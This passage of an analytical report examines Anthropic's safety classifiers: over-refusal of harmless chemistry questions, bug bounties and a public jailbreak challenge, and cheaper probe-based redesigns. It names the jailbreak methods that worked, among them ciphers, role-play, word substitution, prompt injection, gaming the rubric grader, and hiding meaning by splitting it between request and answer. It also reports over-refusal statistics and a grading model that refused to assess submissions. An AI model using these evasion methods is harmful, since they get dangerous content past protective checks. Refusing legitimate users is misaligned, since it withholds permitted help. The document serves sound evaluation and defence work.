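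Claude by itself refused 3.6% of these 1,000 conversations. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, raising the number of refusals from 36 to 70. This 3.4-point increase is about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general traffic. Both figures come from small counts (34 and 19 blocks), so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16.

Some of these blocks may have been correct. Sharma and colleagues describe the conversations as benign, but they asked the selecting model only whether each conversation was about chemistry, and their instructions listed buying chemicals as a topic to include. A few people in WildChat may have asked about nerve agents. Claude itself refused 36 conversations, which suggests that some requests looked questionable.

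Another weakness is that the researchers had set the thresholds partly by limiting false positives on WildChat, the collection these chats came from. This makes the classifiers look better than they are, and chemists elsewhere might see more refusals.

The classifiers blocked a larger share of everyday chemistry chats than of MMLU's exam questions, which is also odd. Length may explain the difference, since a score has fewer chances to spike during a short exam question. Chats also contain garbled text, role-play and other oddities that exam writers avoid.

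### How the burden falls on users

If a novelist and a chemistry student each have ten conversations with Claude in a week, and each conversation has an independent chance of an extra refusal, the novelist, at the average rate of 0.38%, has about a 4% chance of at least one that week. The student, at 3.4%, has about a 29% chance. If the student asked ten questions as hard as those in GPQA, the chance would be about 95%.

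Refusals cluster by user because people return to the same subjects. A student whose coursework resembles forbidden content may get refusals day after day, while a classmate on another course may never see one. The average refusal rate for all chemistry chats probably hides differences among users as large as the differences it shows between chemistry and other subjects.

Even so, chemists may not account for most of the extra refusals. That depends on how much of the traffic is about chemistry, which Sharma and colleagues don't report. The table uses assumed extra-refusal rates of 3.4% for chemistry conversations and 0.38% on average across all traffic.

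| Chemistry's share of conversations | Chemistry's share of extra refusals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 89% |

The calculation is rough because it combines two populations, ChatGPT users and Claude.ai users. But most of the extra refusals go to people who weren't discussing chemistry, unless chemistry makes up more than about one conversation in eighteen. Some of these people may have triggered the rule against ciphers or sent text that the classifier couldn't read.

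New permitted categories can reduce refusals of chemistry questions, but refusals scattered over other subjects are harder to fix this way because they may have no subject in common. Without a breakdown of the 19 conversations by topic, readers can't tell which group matters more. One person could read all 19 in less than a day, and the breakdown would be more useful than reporting the average to a second decimal place.

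### Larger classifiers

Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions in both MMLU and GPQA, though only in a comparison at the 20% setting. Sharma and colleagues conclude that such refusals result from limited model capability, will become less common as models improve, and are not an inevitable result of the method.

The remedy conflicts with the move from Sonnet to the smaller Haiku. Refusals on general traffic still fell because other improvements outweighed the effect of using a smaller model. The smaller model may have done worse on hard chemistry, but Sharma and colleagues give no GPQA result for the prototype that would show this.

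Capability can't be the whole explanation if the written rule is unclear. Even a classifier with perfect accuracy on graduate chemistry couldn't determine from the rule where the permitted list ends. A larger model might place that limit better because it is better at identifying dangerous compounds, but the placement would still depend on what it learned before it was trained on the lists.

### Classifiers that only follow instructions

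Sharma and colleagues also counted refusals by three untrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet filters: one given only instructions, one that also reasoned step by step, and one that was also given 32 examples. All three added more refusals on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations than the trained classifiers did, even though they let more attacks through. The ranking of the four systems by refusals is somewhat uncertain, because a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in this sample is only ten or twenty conversations.

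The version given only instructions is the most informative comparison for the input classifier. It used the same template as the trained classifier, word for word, including the warning against excessive zeal. The trained classifier did better despite being a smaller model, so neither the instructions nor model size can explain the difference. The training examples are the most likely cause.

However, the template describes the rule only in general terms. It instructs Sonnet to judge whether the text could help someone cause widespread harm with chemical weapons, but omits the two lists. Sonnet was therefore given no information about the permitted categories, except through any examples it was given. A fairer comparison of training with instructions would include both lists, two pages in all, in the prompt. If Sonnet's refusal rate then fell to that of the trained classifiers, a developer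 could get most of the benefit of a permitted list without generating any training data.

Adding more examples to the prompt improves the classifier, and a developer could also use that gain to refuse fewer people. To test this, the researchers collected training examples that Sonnet had misclassified when given only instructions, chose some at random, and alternated harmful and harmless ones. They used only examples shorter than 1,000 tokens so that many would fit in one prompt. Such short examples can teach a model little about the long documents that real users paste in. The method is also hard to combine with streaming.

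## Paying people to break the system

Anthropic has twice let large numbers of outsiders attack the classifiers, and the two tests are easy to confuse.

| | Invited programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two months, after a call for applicants in August 2024 | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| System | Prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version |
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
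| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answers to every question | No report | Four entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

### The invited testers

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws), handled the reports. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the applicants who scored high. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of the 405 invited testers as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

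The testers got ten questions and a description of how the system worked. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered. For most of the programme, testers also learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which a real attacker could not do.

The figure of 4,720 hours is an estimate from usage logs. The researchers divided time into equal blocks and counted a tester as working throughout any block in which they sent a query. With 15-minute blocks, for example, queries at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:40 would count as half an hour. They chose the block length whose totals best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey.

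The 90% interval for total testing time runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is a cautious figure based on the low end. The interval is wide because the basic method gave ranges that were too narrow. When the researchers tested it on held-out survey respondents, they needed a nominal 99.9% interval to capture the reported total 90% of the time. Testers may also have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate.

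### Grading answers with a rubric

A language model graded the answers against a rubric, a list of points that a full answer would normally contain. For each rubric, a helpful-only model answered the forbidden question five times. Another model listed the key points in each answer and merged the lists, keeping the points that most answers shared. The grader gave a tester's answer one credit for each rubric point it mentioned, in any wording or language.

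In the invited programme, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers, rounded up. For example, if the helpful-only answers average 9 points on a 12-point rubric, the pass mark is 5.

Grading with a rubric measures whether an answer mentions the right topics, and mentioning them is easier than explaining how to do something dangerous. Many testers reworded a forbidden question until it sounded harmless. Claude then wrote about a related legitimate subject, and its answer shared enough terms with the rubric to pass. One submission on a toxin scored 8 out of 12, although the prompt named neither the toxin nor its source.

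Other testers asked for very long answers. Suppose a page of general laboratory advice has a 10% chance of mentioning any given point on the rubric. One page would score about 1 out of 12 on average, while ten pages would score about 8 if the chances were independent. The longer answer would pass without being any more dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the testers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. The researchers read some of the high-scoring answers and judged them less useful for causing harm than an unrestricted model's answers. The number of answers that passed therefore probably overstates how much dangerous information the testers obtained.

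The same finding weakens the evidence that the classifiers are robust. Testers got paid for answers with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, and rewording was an easy way to reach that threshold. They spent some of the 4,720 hours satisfying the grader, so they spent less time trying to get past the classifiers than the total suggests. The grader could also miss harmful answers, such as one giving a correct method that none of the five model answers used.

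### What the invited testers achieved

HackerOne received 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, most of them invalid or off-topic, and analysed the other 85. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model, but nine answered more than six at that level. When the researchers required detail similar to a helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

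Whether this counts as finding no universal jailbreak depends on how many questions a report must answer and in how much detail. The paper's definition requires the "vast majority" of questions, and nine out of ten would arguably qualify. The claim is strongest when answers must be fully detailed, because no single report answered more than half of the questions at that level. Some reports came much closer to a universal jailbreak when answers needed only half the detail.

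The results also depend on the choice of questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so at most four could have answered all ten. If Anthropic had replaced the hardest question with an easier one, the best reports might have looked considerably stronger.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software that connected the output classifier to the model. After the classifier flagged an answer, the user could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or very roughly 100 words. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report, because the classifier had flagged the harmful text. This is a fair way to judge the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the text. The fault shows why developers need to test the whole system that users interact with.

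The prototype's refusal rate also limits what the result shows. A filter that refuses 44% of ordinary conversations blocks many disguised requests simply because it blocks so much. The programme showed that classifiers with this refusal rate could withstand skilled attackers for two months, but it did not show whether a system people would want to use could do the same.

### From answers to real danger

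Sharma and colleagues used the best tester's results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone with a long technical task. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with partial detail. Without classifiers, the attacker always gets full detail. With them, the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and partial detail for the rest, so the average chance of success per step is

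0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The classifiers reduce the chance of completing a task of *N* steps by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^*N*, which is about 8 for ten steps and about 36,000 for 50. The researchers' own simulation gave a median factor of about 100,000 for 50 steps.

These large numbers assume the attacker gets only one try at each step. If the attacker could notice a failure and retry once, with the same chance of success, the reduction for 50 steps would fall from 36,000 to about 190. The researchers acknowledge that novices could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions, and they present the model as an illustration. The model supports the general idea that unreliable help is worth much less in a long process, but it cannot quantify the protection.

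### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues first tested the newer chemical-weapons classifiers, which refused far fewer ordinary users, on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers built them by combining published jailbreak methods, methods from Anthropic's internal testing, and changes to the text such as translation.

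The researchers graded these answers differently from those in the invited programme, so success rates from the two tests are not comparable. An answer needed only a quarter of the average helpful-only score, with a minimum of two points, so the pass mark in the 12-point example would be 3. Before scoring, a model converted coded answers into plain English. After scoring, another model had to confirm that the text answered the question. The researchers added this check because grading by the rubric alone had marked harmless answers as harmful.

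The uncertainty in the 4.4% is larger than the roughly 0.4 percentage points either way expected from 10,000 independent attacks, because the attacks shared components and covered just ten questions. The researchers also used their jailbreak data set to choose the blocking thresholds. This probably makes the classifiers look better than they are, though the effect should be small because there were only two thresholds to adjust.

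The 4.4% success rate is per attempt, and a determined attacker makes many attempts. If outcomes were independent, someone who tried 50 of these attacks at random would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Getting one answer is still far from a universal jailbreak, and no single transformation in the test got answers to all ten questions. The test is good for comparing versions of the classifiers, but it provides little evidence of how they would hold up against a person who studies each refusal and invents a new attack.

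### The public challenge

Anthropic opened the public challenge on the day it announced the classifiers. Each of the eight levels required a detailed answer to a different question. An automatic grader checked submissions by comparing them with the output of a model without safeguards.

Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, an average of nearly 900 per person. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total probably leaves out anyone who tried but never passed it.

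On 5 February, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did on days six and seven, perhaps because they learned from earlier failures or because the prizes attracted more effort. Either way, a longer challenge might well have produced more successes.

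Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions and he had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Andres Aldana also passed every level without a universal method. Anthropic also paid the two entrants who had missed the announced prizes, bringing the total to $55,000.

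Distinguishing a universal jailbreak from a set of separate ones took some judgement. According to an 11 February update in The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike reported that one participant had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two days later, Anthropic announced that somebody had found one. According to The Decoder, Leike took the result to mean that classifiers help but are not enough on their own.

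The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, which plants instructions for the model inside other text. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists the same methods. Ciphers worked despite the design's blanket rule against coded communication, so the rule did not reliably stop attackers.

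There were too few successful attacks to conclude that the prototype was stronger, even though it withstood more hours of attack. If successes occurred at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 4,720 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in about 1,600 hours. Finding one in 3,700 hours would be compatible with rates from one in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000. The ranges overlap heavily, and the tests also used different questions and different people.

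The challenge establishes that a universal jailbreak existed for this version of the classifiers and that outsiders could find it within a week, since one success is enough to show both. It can't show how many others there were or how much effort the next one would have taken.

### Mistakes by the grader

Anthropic used Claude to grade submissions to the public challenge, but Claude sometimes refused to assess the dangerous text in them. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

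These errors probably had little effect on the final result. Most participants who got a refusal submitted again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, who were the most likely to have missed a full success because of a grading error.

The published review concentrates on refusals, which made the challenge harder than intended. It does not estimate how often the grader passed answers with little useful information, although that was the main problem in the invited programme. The number of people who passed each level may therefore be too high.

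### How the challenge differed from a real attack

Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack partly because participants learned almost immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to see whether they worked, which would be slow, expensive and dangerous for a novice trying to make a weapon.

Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, and a participant in the challenge could fail hundreds of times without losing access. On a live service, Anthropic could look for and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers. Participants therefore had an advantage over attackers on a live service. The advantage is large if Anthropic notices attacks quickly, and much smaller if an attacker spreads attempts over many accounts or practises on a similar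 system elsewhere.

In other ways, the participants had a harder task than some attackers would. They had one week, while a group of attackers could take months, and they had to get answers to all eight questions. Senft-Grupp's method was only borderline universal because it involved giving Claude part of an answer, but a chemist who already knew that part could use the same approach.

Anthropic's account also gives no refusal rate for the filter used in the challenge, so readers can't tell how strict it was or whether it was the system that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on Claude.ai. If it refused more than that, participants might have broken the version ordinary users would tolerate in less time.

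### Later bounties

In the invitation-only programme of May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects. Testers from the 2024 programme took part alongside new applicants. The programme was due to end on 18 May. Anthropic moved the participants on to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May but reported no results at that point, so it is unknown whether anyone won the money.

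At the same time, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks already circulating on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. This covers a gap in the earlier tests, because an attacker can use a jailbreak somebody else has posted instead of discovering one.

The bounty has since become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, and must get it to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Judging accuracy should make it harder to win with long, vague text. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies.

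The permanent programme is also meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring notices new attacks, which the frozen challenge could not do. Anthropic's plan for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the stricter safeguards it applies to more capable models, includes the bounty alongside real-time classifiers and more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards.

The top reward has more than doubled since 2024. In ordinary computer security, a rising price can mean that flaws have become harder to find or that the buyer has more to lose. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and participants can't help because they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

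Anthropic has good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret, but fewer to withhold the totals from its permanent bounty. It could publish the number of testers, hours, reports and payments each year without helping attackers, as it did for the first programme. Until it does, outsiders know what the bounty offers but cannot judge how well the classifiers have resisted attacks in it.

Claims made outside a bounty are hard to settle too. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to Eduard Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the others contained only general information already available to the public. It also said it had found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Anthropic may be right, but it was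 judging its own system, and readers can't check its account without the outputs.

Anthropic's bounty for hacking-related jailbreaks grades success more finely. According to the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the ratings take into account how widely known a method is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and whether it works for a single prompt, one type of prompt or everything asked afterwards. This partly addresses Simon Willison's complaint about the 2025 challenge, since a method that works for only some requests still receives a rating. A similar scale for weapons questions would make partial successes easier to compare, such as the nine reports from 2024 with answers to more than six questions out of ten.

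## Rebuilding the system to cost less and refuse less

The 2025 classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic described a redesign that adds about 1% and refuses fewer harmless requests, though refusals fell much less than the company's headline figure suggests.

### What the 2025 classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from token counts and Anthropic's customer prices, which differ for tokens a model reads and tokens it writes. In their sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average exchange had about 19,323 input tokens and 607 answer tokens. The input classifier reads the whole input and writes one token, its verdict. The output classifier reads the answer and writes no tokens, because its value head produces a score directly.

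Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model's price had just fallen to $0.80 per million tokens read and $4 per million written (Anthropic, *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock*), from $1 and $5 (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*, December 2024). The table's figures for the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are based on assumed prices of $3 and $15, the same as those Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* lists for the later Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

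| Step | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | $57.97 |
| Claude writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | $9.11 |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | $15.46 |
| Input classifier writes its verdict | 1 | $4.00 | Less than $0.01 |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | $0.49 |

Claude costs $67.08 and the classifiers add $15.95, or 23.8%. The small difference from the published figure is probably due to rounding. The close match suggests that the assumed Sonnet price is right and that the researchers used the reduced Haiku price, since the earlier price would give 29.7%.

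Reading the user's input accounts for 97% of the classifiers' compute. Even if the output classifier used no compute, the overhead would fall only from 23.8% to 23.1%. To reduce it substantially, the developers had to find a way to check long inputs with less compute.

The classifier's size matters just as much. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, and at these prices they would have added about 89% to the cost of running it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the total cost.

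The estimate is rough because prices include a profit margin and may not follow computing costs closely. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete, but on a live service it has to check the answer token by token as Claude writes it.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 design also had a weakness that making it cheaper would not have fixed. Its input classifier checked only the request, and its output classifier checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide the meaning of an exchange by splitting it between the request and the answer, so that neither looked harmful by itself.

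Such disguises make Claude less capable, because it has to decode the request and encode the answer while solving the problem. When the researchers tested two of them on science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They worry that the gap between the two suggests attackers could find other disguises that reduce its accuracy even less.

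Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It scores the request before Claude replies, as the input classifier did, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it. The system stores the classifier's work on the request, so the classifier doesn't have to reread a long document for every batch. The classifier needed no special training. The researchers let their standard input classifier read on into the answer and found that it worked well.

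Context can also prevent false refusals. A paragraph about the effects of nerve agents may look alarming on its own but harmless after a question about a treaty. On live traffic, the system with the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the researchers' version of the older design. The researchers had set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the two systems guarded different Claude models, so some of the difference may come from what their users ask.

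Because its input includes the request, an exchange classifier may also classify the exchange by the question and give little weight to the answer, as the first output filter built by Lenin and colleagues often did. A chemist who asked an alarming question and got a harmless answer would then be no better off than before. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test for this, such as pairing one question with a safe and an unsafe answer.

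The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to using a Haiku-sized model to read the answers, where their version of the older design used a smaller one. By the 2025 paper's method, this change should cost very little, because reading 607 more tokens adds only about 3% to the cost of reading 19,323. They must have measured cost in a way that gives answers more weight. Reading an answer in batches is probably less efficient than reading it once, and reusing stored work from earlier turns may make long inputs cheaper than their list price. The team's cost figures are therefore useful for comparing the newer systems with each other, but they don't convert exactly into a percentage of Claude's own cost.

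### Escalating before refusing

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a weak classifier can recognise many of them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore placed a small screening classifier in front of a larger one made from Claude Haiku 4.5, an arrangement called a cascade. Both classifiers read the request and the answer together. The screening classifier passes any exchange it flags as suspicious to the Haiku classifier, which is the only one that can refuse.

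Its running cost for each exchange is

screening cost + *f* × Haiku classifier's cost,

where *f* is the share of traffic that the screening classifier escalates. The screening classifier costs about a third as much as the Haiku classifier, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The screening classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, about 77%, because it reads everything.

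The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the new Haiku classifier and other software improvements, which together cut the cost by a factor of three without screening. Screening cut it by a further factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 predicted by the simple calculation.

Escalation also changes how false alarms affect users. In the 2025 design, either classifier could refuse an exchange alone, so their false alarms added up, whereas the cascade refuses only when both classifiers flag the exchange. A screening classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges would be intolerable if it could refuse them, but in the cascade its mistakes alone add only some computing time and a short delay. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a customer's request to a manager.

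The same rule helps an attacker, who now needs to get past only one of the classifiers. Suppose the screening classifier escalates 99% of attacks and the Haiku classifier detects 95% of those it receives. The cascade then stops about 94%, and no improvement to the Haiku classifier can raise that above 99%. Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, but an attacker would look for the exceptions. In their 2025 study of cheaper filters, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already warned that putting an easily fooled model in front of a strong one may open up new attacks.

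### Reusing Claude's own computation

Since the screening classifier accounted for most of the remaining computing overhead, the next step was to replace it with a probe, which doesn't have to read the text itself because it uses numbers Claude already produces while reading. Each layer of Claude produces a long list of these numbers, called activations, at every token and uses them to work out what comes next. The probe applies learned weights to the activations to produce a score, much as the value head of the 2025 output classifier did with that classifier's own internal state.

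A probe adds very little computation. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested the idea on requests about biological weapons. They looked only at users' inputs, partly because inputs make up the vast majority of the tokens a filter has to process. The harmful test examples were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from the testers who had attacked the prototype. They compared separate classifiers of different sizes with several ways of reusing the large model's computation.

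| Method | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe at the end of an added question about harm | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
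| Last layer of the model, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The compute estimates for the methods that reuse the model are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Even so, retraining one layer performed about as well as a separate model that needs several times more compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the large model's earlier layers had already extracted most of the useful information.

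Averaging the scores of all tokens performed poorly, which matters for long documents. If an input of 19,323 tokens scores 0.02 except for a dangerous 50-token passage that scores 0.90, the average is only 0.022. The probe instead uses the highest value of a moving average, which gives most weight to recent tokens and so rises to nearly 0.90 during the passage.

The researchers also used these methods to screen traffic for a classifier as large as the guarded model. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut the computation required more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some two-stage combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two models make different mistakes, so the screening stage clears more harmless text that the large classifier would have flagged than harmful text it would have caught.

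The testers wrote their prompts to attack other classifiers on another model, so nobody had attacked these probes directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do worse against people who target them, partly because a probe depends on the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic later argued the opposite, that Claude's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final answer. Only attacks on a system with a probe can settle the disagreement, and Anthropic's later bounty produced some.

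### Training the probe on harmless openings

A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm at an isolated spike or a harmless opening, as the 2025 output classifier could. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the scores and the training loss to address these false alarms.

They first smoothed the probe's raw scores (logits) by averaging them over the last *M* tokens before converting them to probabilities. An isolated spike then has little effect, while a dangerous passage keeps the average high. In the invented sentence about soap and lye, averaging over four words lowers the highest score from 0.70 to about 0.13, below the threshold of 0.60, so the answer continues.

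In tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Shorter windows left in more noise, and longer ones made the probe perform worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages. On a live service, the system replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

The change to the loss concerns the harmless openings of harmful answers, which the ordinary loss treats as harmful because each example has only one label. The researchers instead used

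loss = the sum, over *t*, of *w*(*t*) × BCE(*y*, *p*(*t*)),

where *y* is the label, *p*(*t*) is the probability from the smoothed score *z*(*t*), and BCE is the same penalty for disagreement with the label as in the 2025 classifiers. The weights are

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*) / τ) / the sum of exp(*z*(*s*) / τ) over all positions *s*.

This formula, called a softmax, gives nearly all the weight to positions with high scores and almost none to those with low scores. The constant τ controls how strong this effect is, and the researchers set it to 1.

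Suppose two invented answers have 20 positions each, and the smoothed score at each position is either −3 (a probability of about 0.05) or +3 (about 0.95). The harmful answer has a harmless opening, so its first ten positions score −3 and its last ten score +3. In the harmless answer, 19 positions score −3 and one scores +3.

| | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
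| Harmful answer with a harmless opening | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless answer with one false alarm | 0.20 | 2.91 |

With equal weights, the harmful answer produces the larger loss, even though the probe scored it sensibly. Training would then raise the opening's score, which would make harmless answers with the same opening look suspicious too. With softmax weights, the probe can give the opening a low score and add almost nothing to the loss. The single false alarm now adds far more to the loss, as it should, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

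Training the 2025 output classifier on the highest score so far served a similar purpose. That method corrects only one position at a time, whereas softmax weights can spread the correction over several. In the researchers' comparison, smoothing and softmax weights each improved the probe, and using both worked better than either alone or the 2025 method.

The researchers tested the probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose attacks were not in the training data. It let fewer attacks through than the small screening classifier and nearly matched the Haiku classifier. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used every layer and higher when it used fewer. The researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, close to the length of an average input on Claude.ai. This made the test set favourable in one respect, since the results don't cover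 the longest documents.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though they all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figures.

### The final rule

In the redesigned system, the probe checks every exchange as Claude writes. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

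final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the final score is above the threshold, the system refuses. The probe's score therefore still counts after it has escalated an exchange, unlike the screening classifier's score in the earlier cascade. The researchers combined the scores because the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes. The two ranked the same attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and combining them let the fewest attacks through. Weighting the two scores equally was close to the best choice.

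Combining the two scores can help or hurt a chemistry student. Suppose the probe gives a question about reaction conditions a raw score of +2, and the threshold for the final score is 0. If the Haiku classifier gives the question −4, a strong sign that it is harmless, the final score is −0.7 and the student gets an answer. If the classifier gives it −2, a weaker sign, the final score is +0.2 and the student gets a refusal, although the classifier alone would have allowed the question. Because the probe tends to flag harmless science and has slightly more than half the weight, students and researchers may benefit less from the redesign than other users.

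Out of a million queries, the system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags would still get an answer. If the probe refused on its own at the same threshold, the system would refuse 110 times as many queries.

The system also costs little because it escalates few exchanges. At list prices, a Haiku 4.5 classifier that read every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would add about 30% to the cost, assuming exchanges were as long as in the 2025 sample. Reading only the 5.5% that are escalated would add about 1.6%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for traffic to the older Claude Opus 4. The figure for Sonnet could be higher than 1.6% if long exchanges, which give the probe more chances to flag something suspicious, make up much of the 5.5%.

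Google DeepMind published a very similar design in the same month, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The two companies thus separately concluded that a probe should screen all traffic and an expensive classifier should examine only what the probe flags.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the redesign with their own version of the 2025 design and with the two intermediate systems. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

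| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries by testers | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100.0% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe and classifier) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

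The final system uses by far the least computing power. It refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design, but more than either of the intermediate systems. Compared with the cascade, it would refuse about 140 more queries per million and use an eighth of the computing power. That may well be a good trade for a company with heavy traffic, but the extra refusals are still a drawback, and they may mainly affect people who ask about science.

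The developers seem to have made this choice fairly late. Another abstract of the paper, on the ICLR 2026 website, presents the cascade as the production system, with a 0.036% refusal rate and a cost 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's. The published conference version instead presents the system with the probe, with a 0.05% refusal rate and a cost 40 times lower than the exchange classifier's.

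### The 87% drop in refusals

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The calculation starts from the 2025 paper's figure of 0.38 percentage points, which measures something different from the 0.05% rate.

| | 0.38 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Refusals added to Claude's own | All queries the classifiers flag |
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | CBRN weapons |
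| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | Queries over one month |

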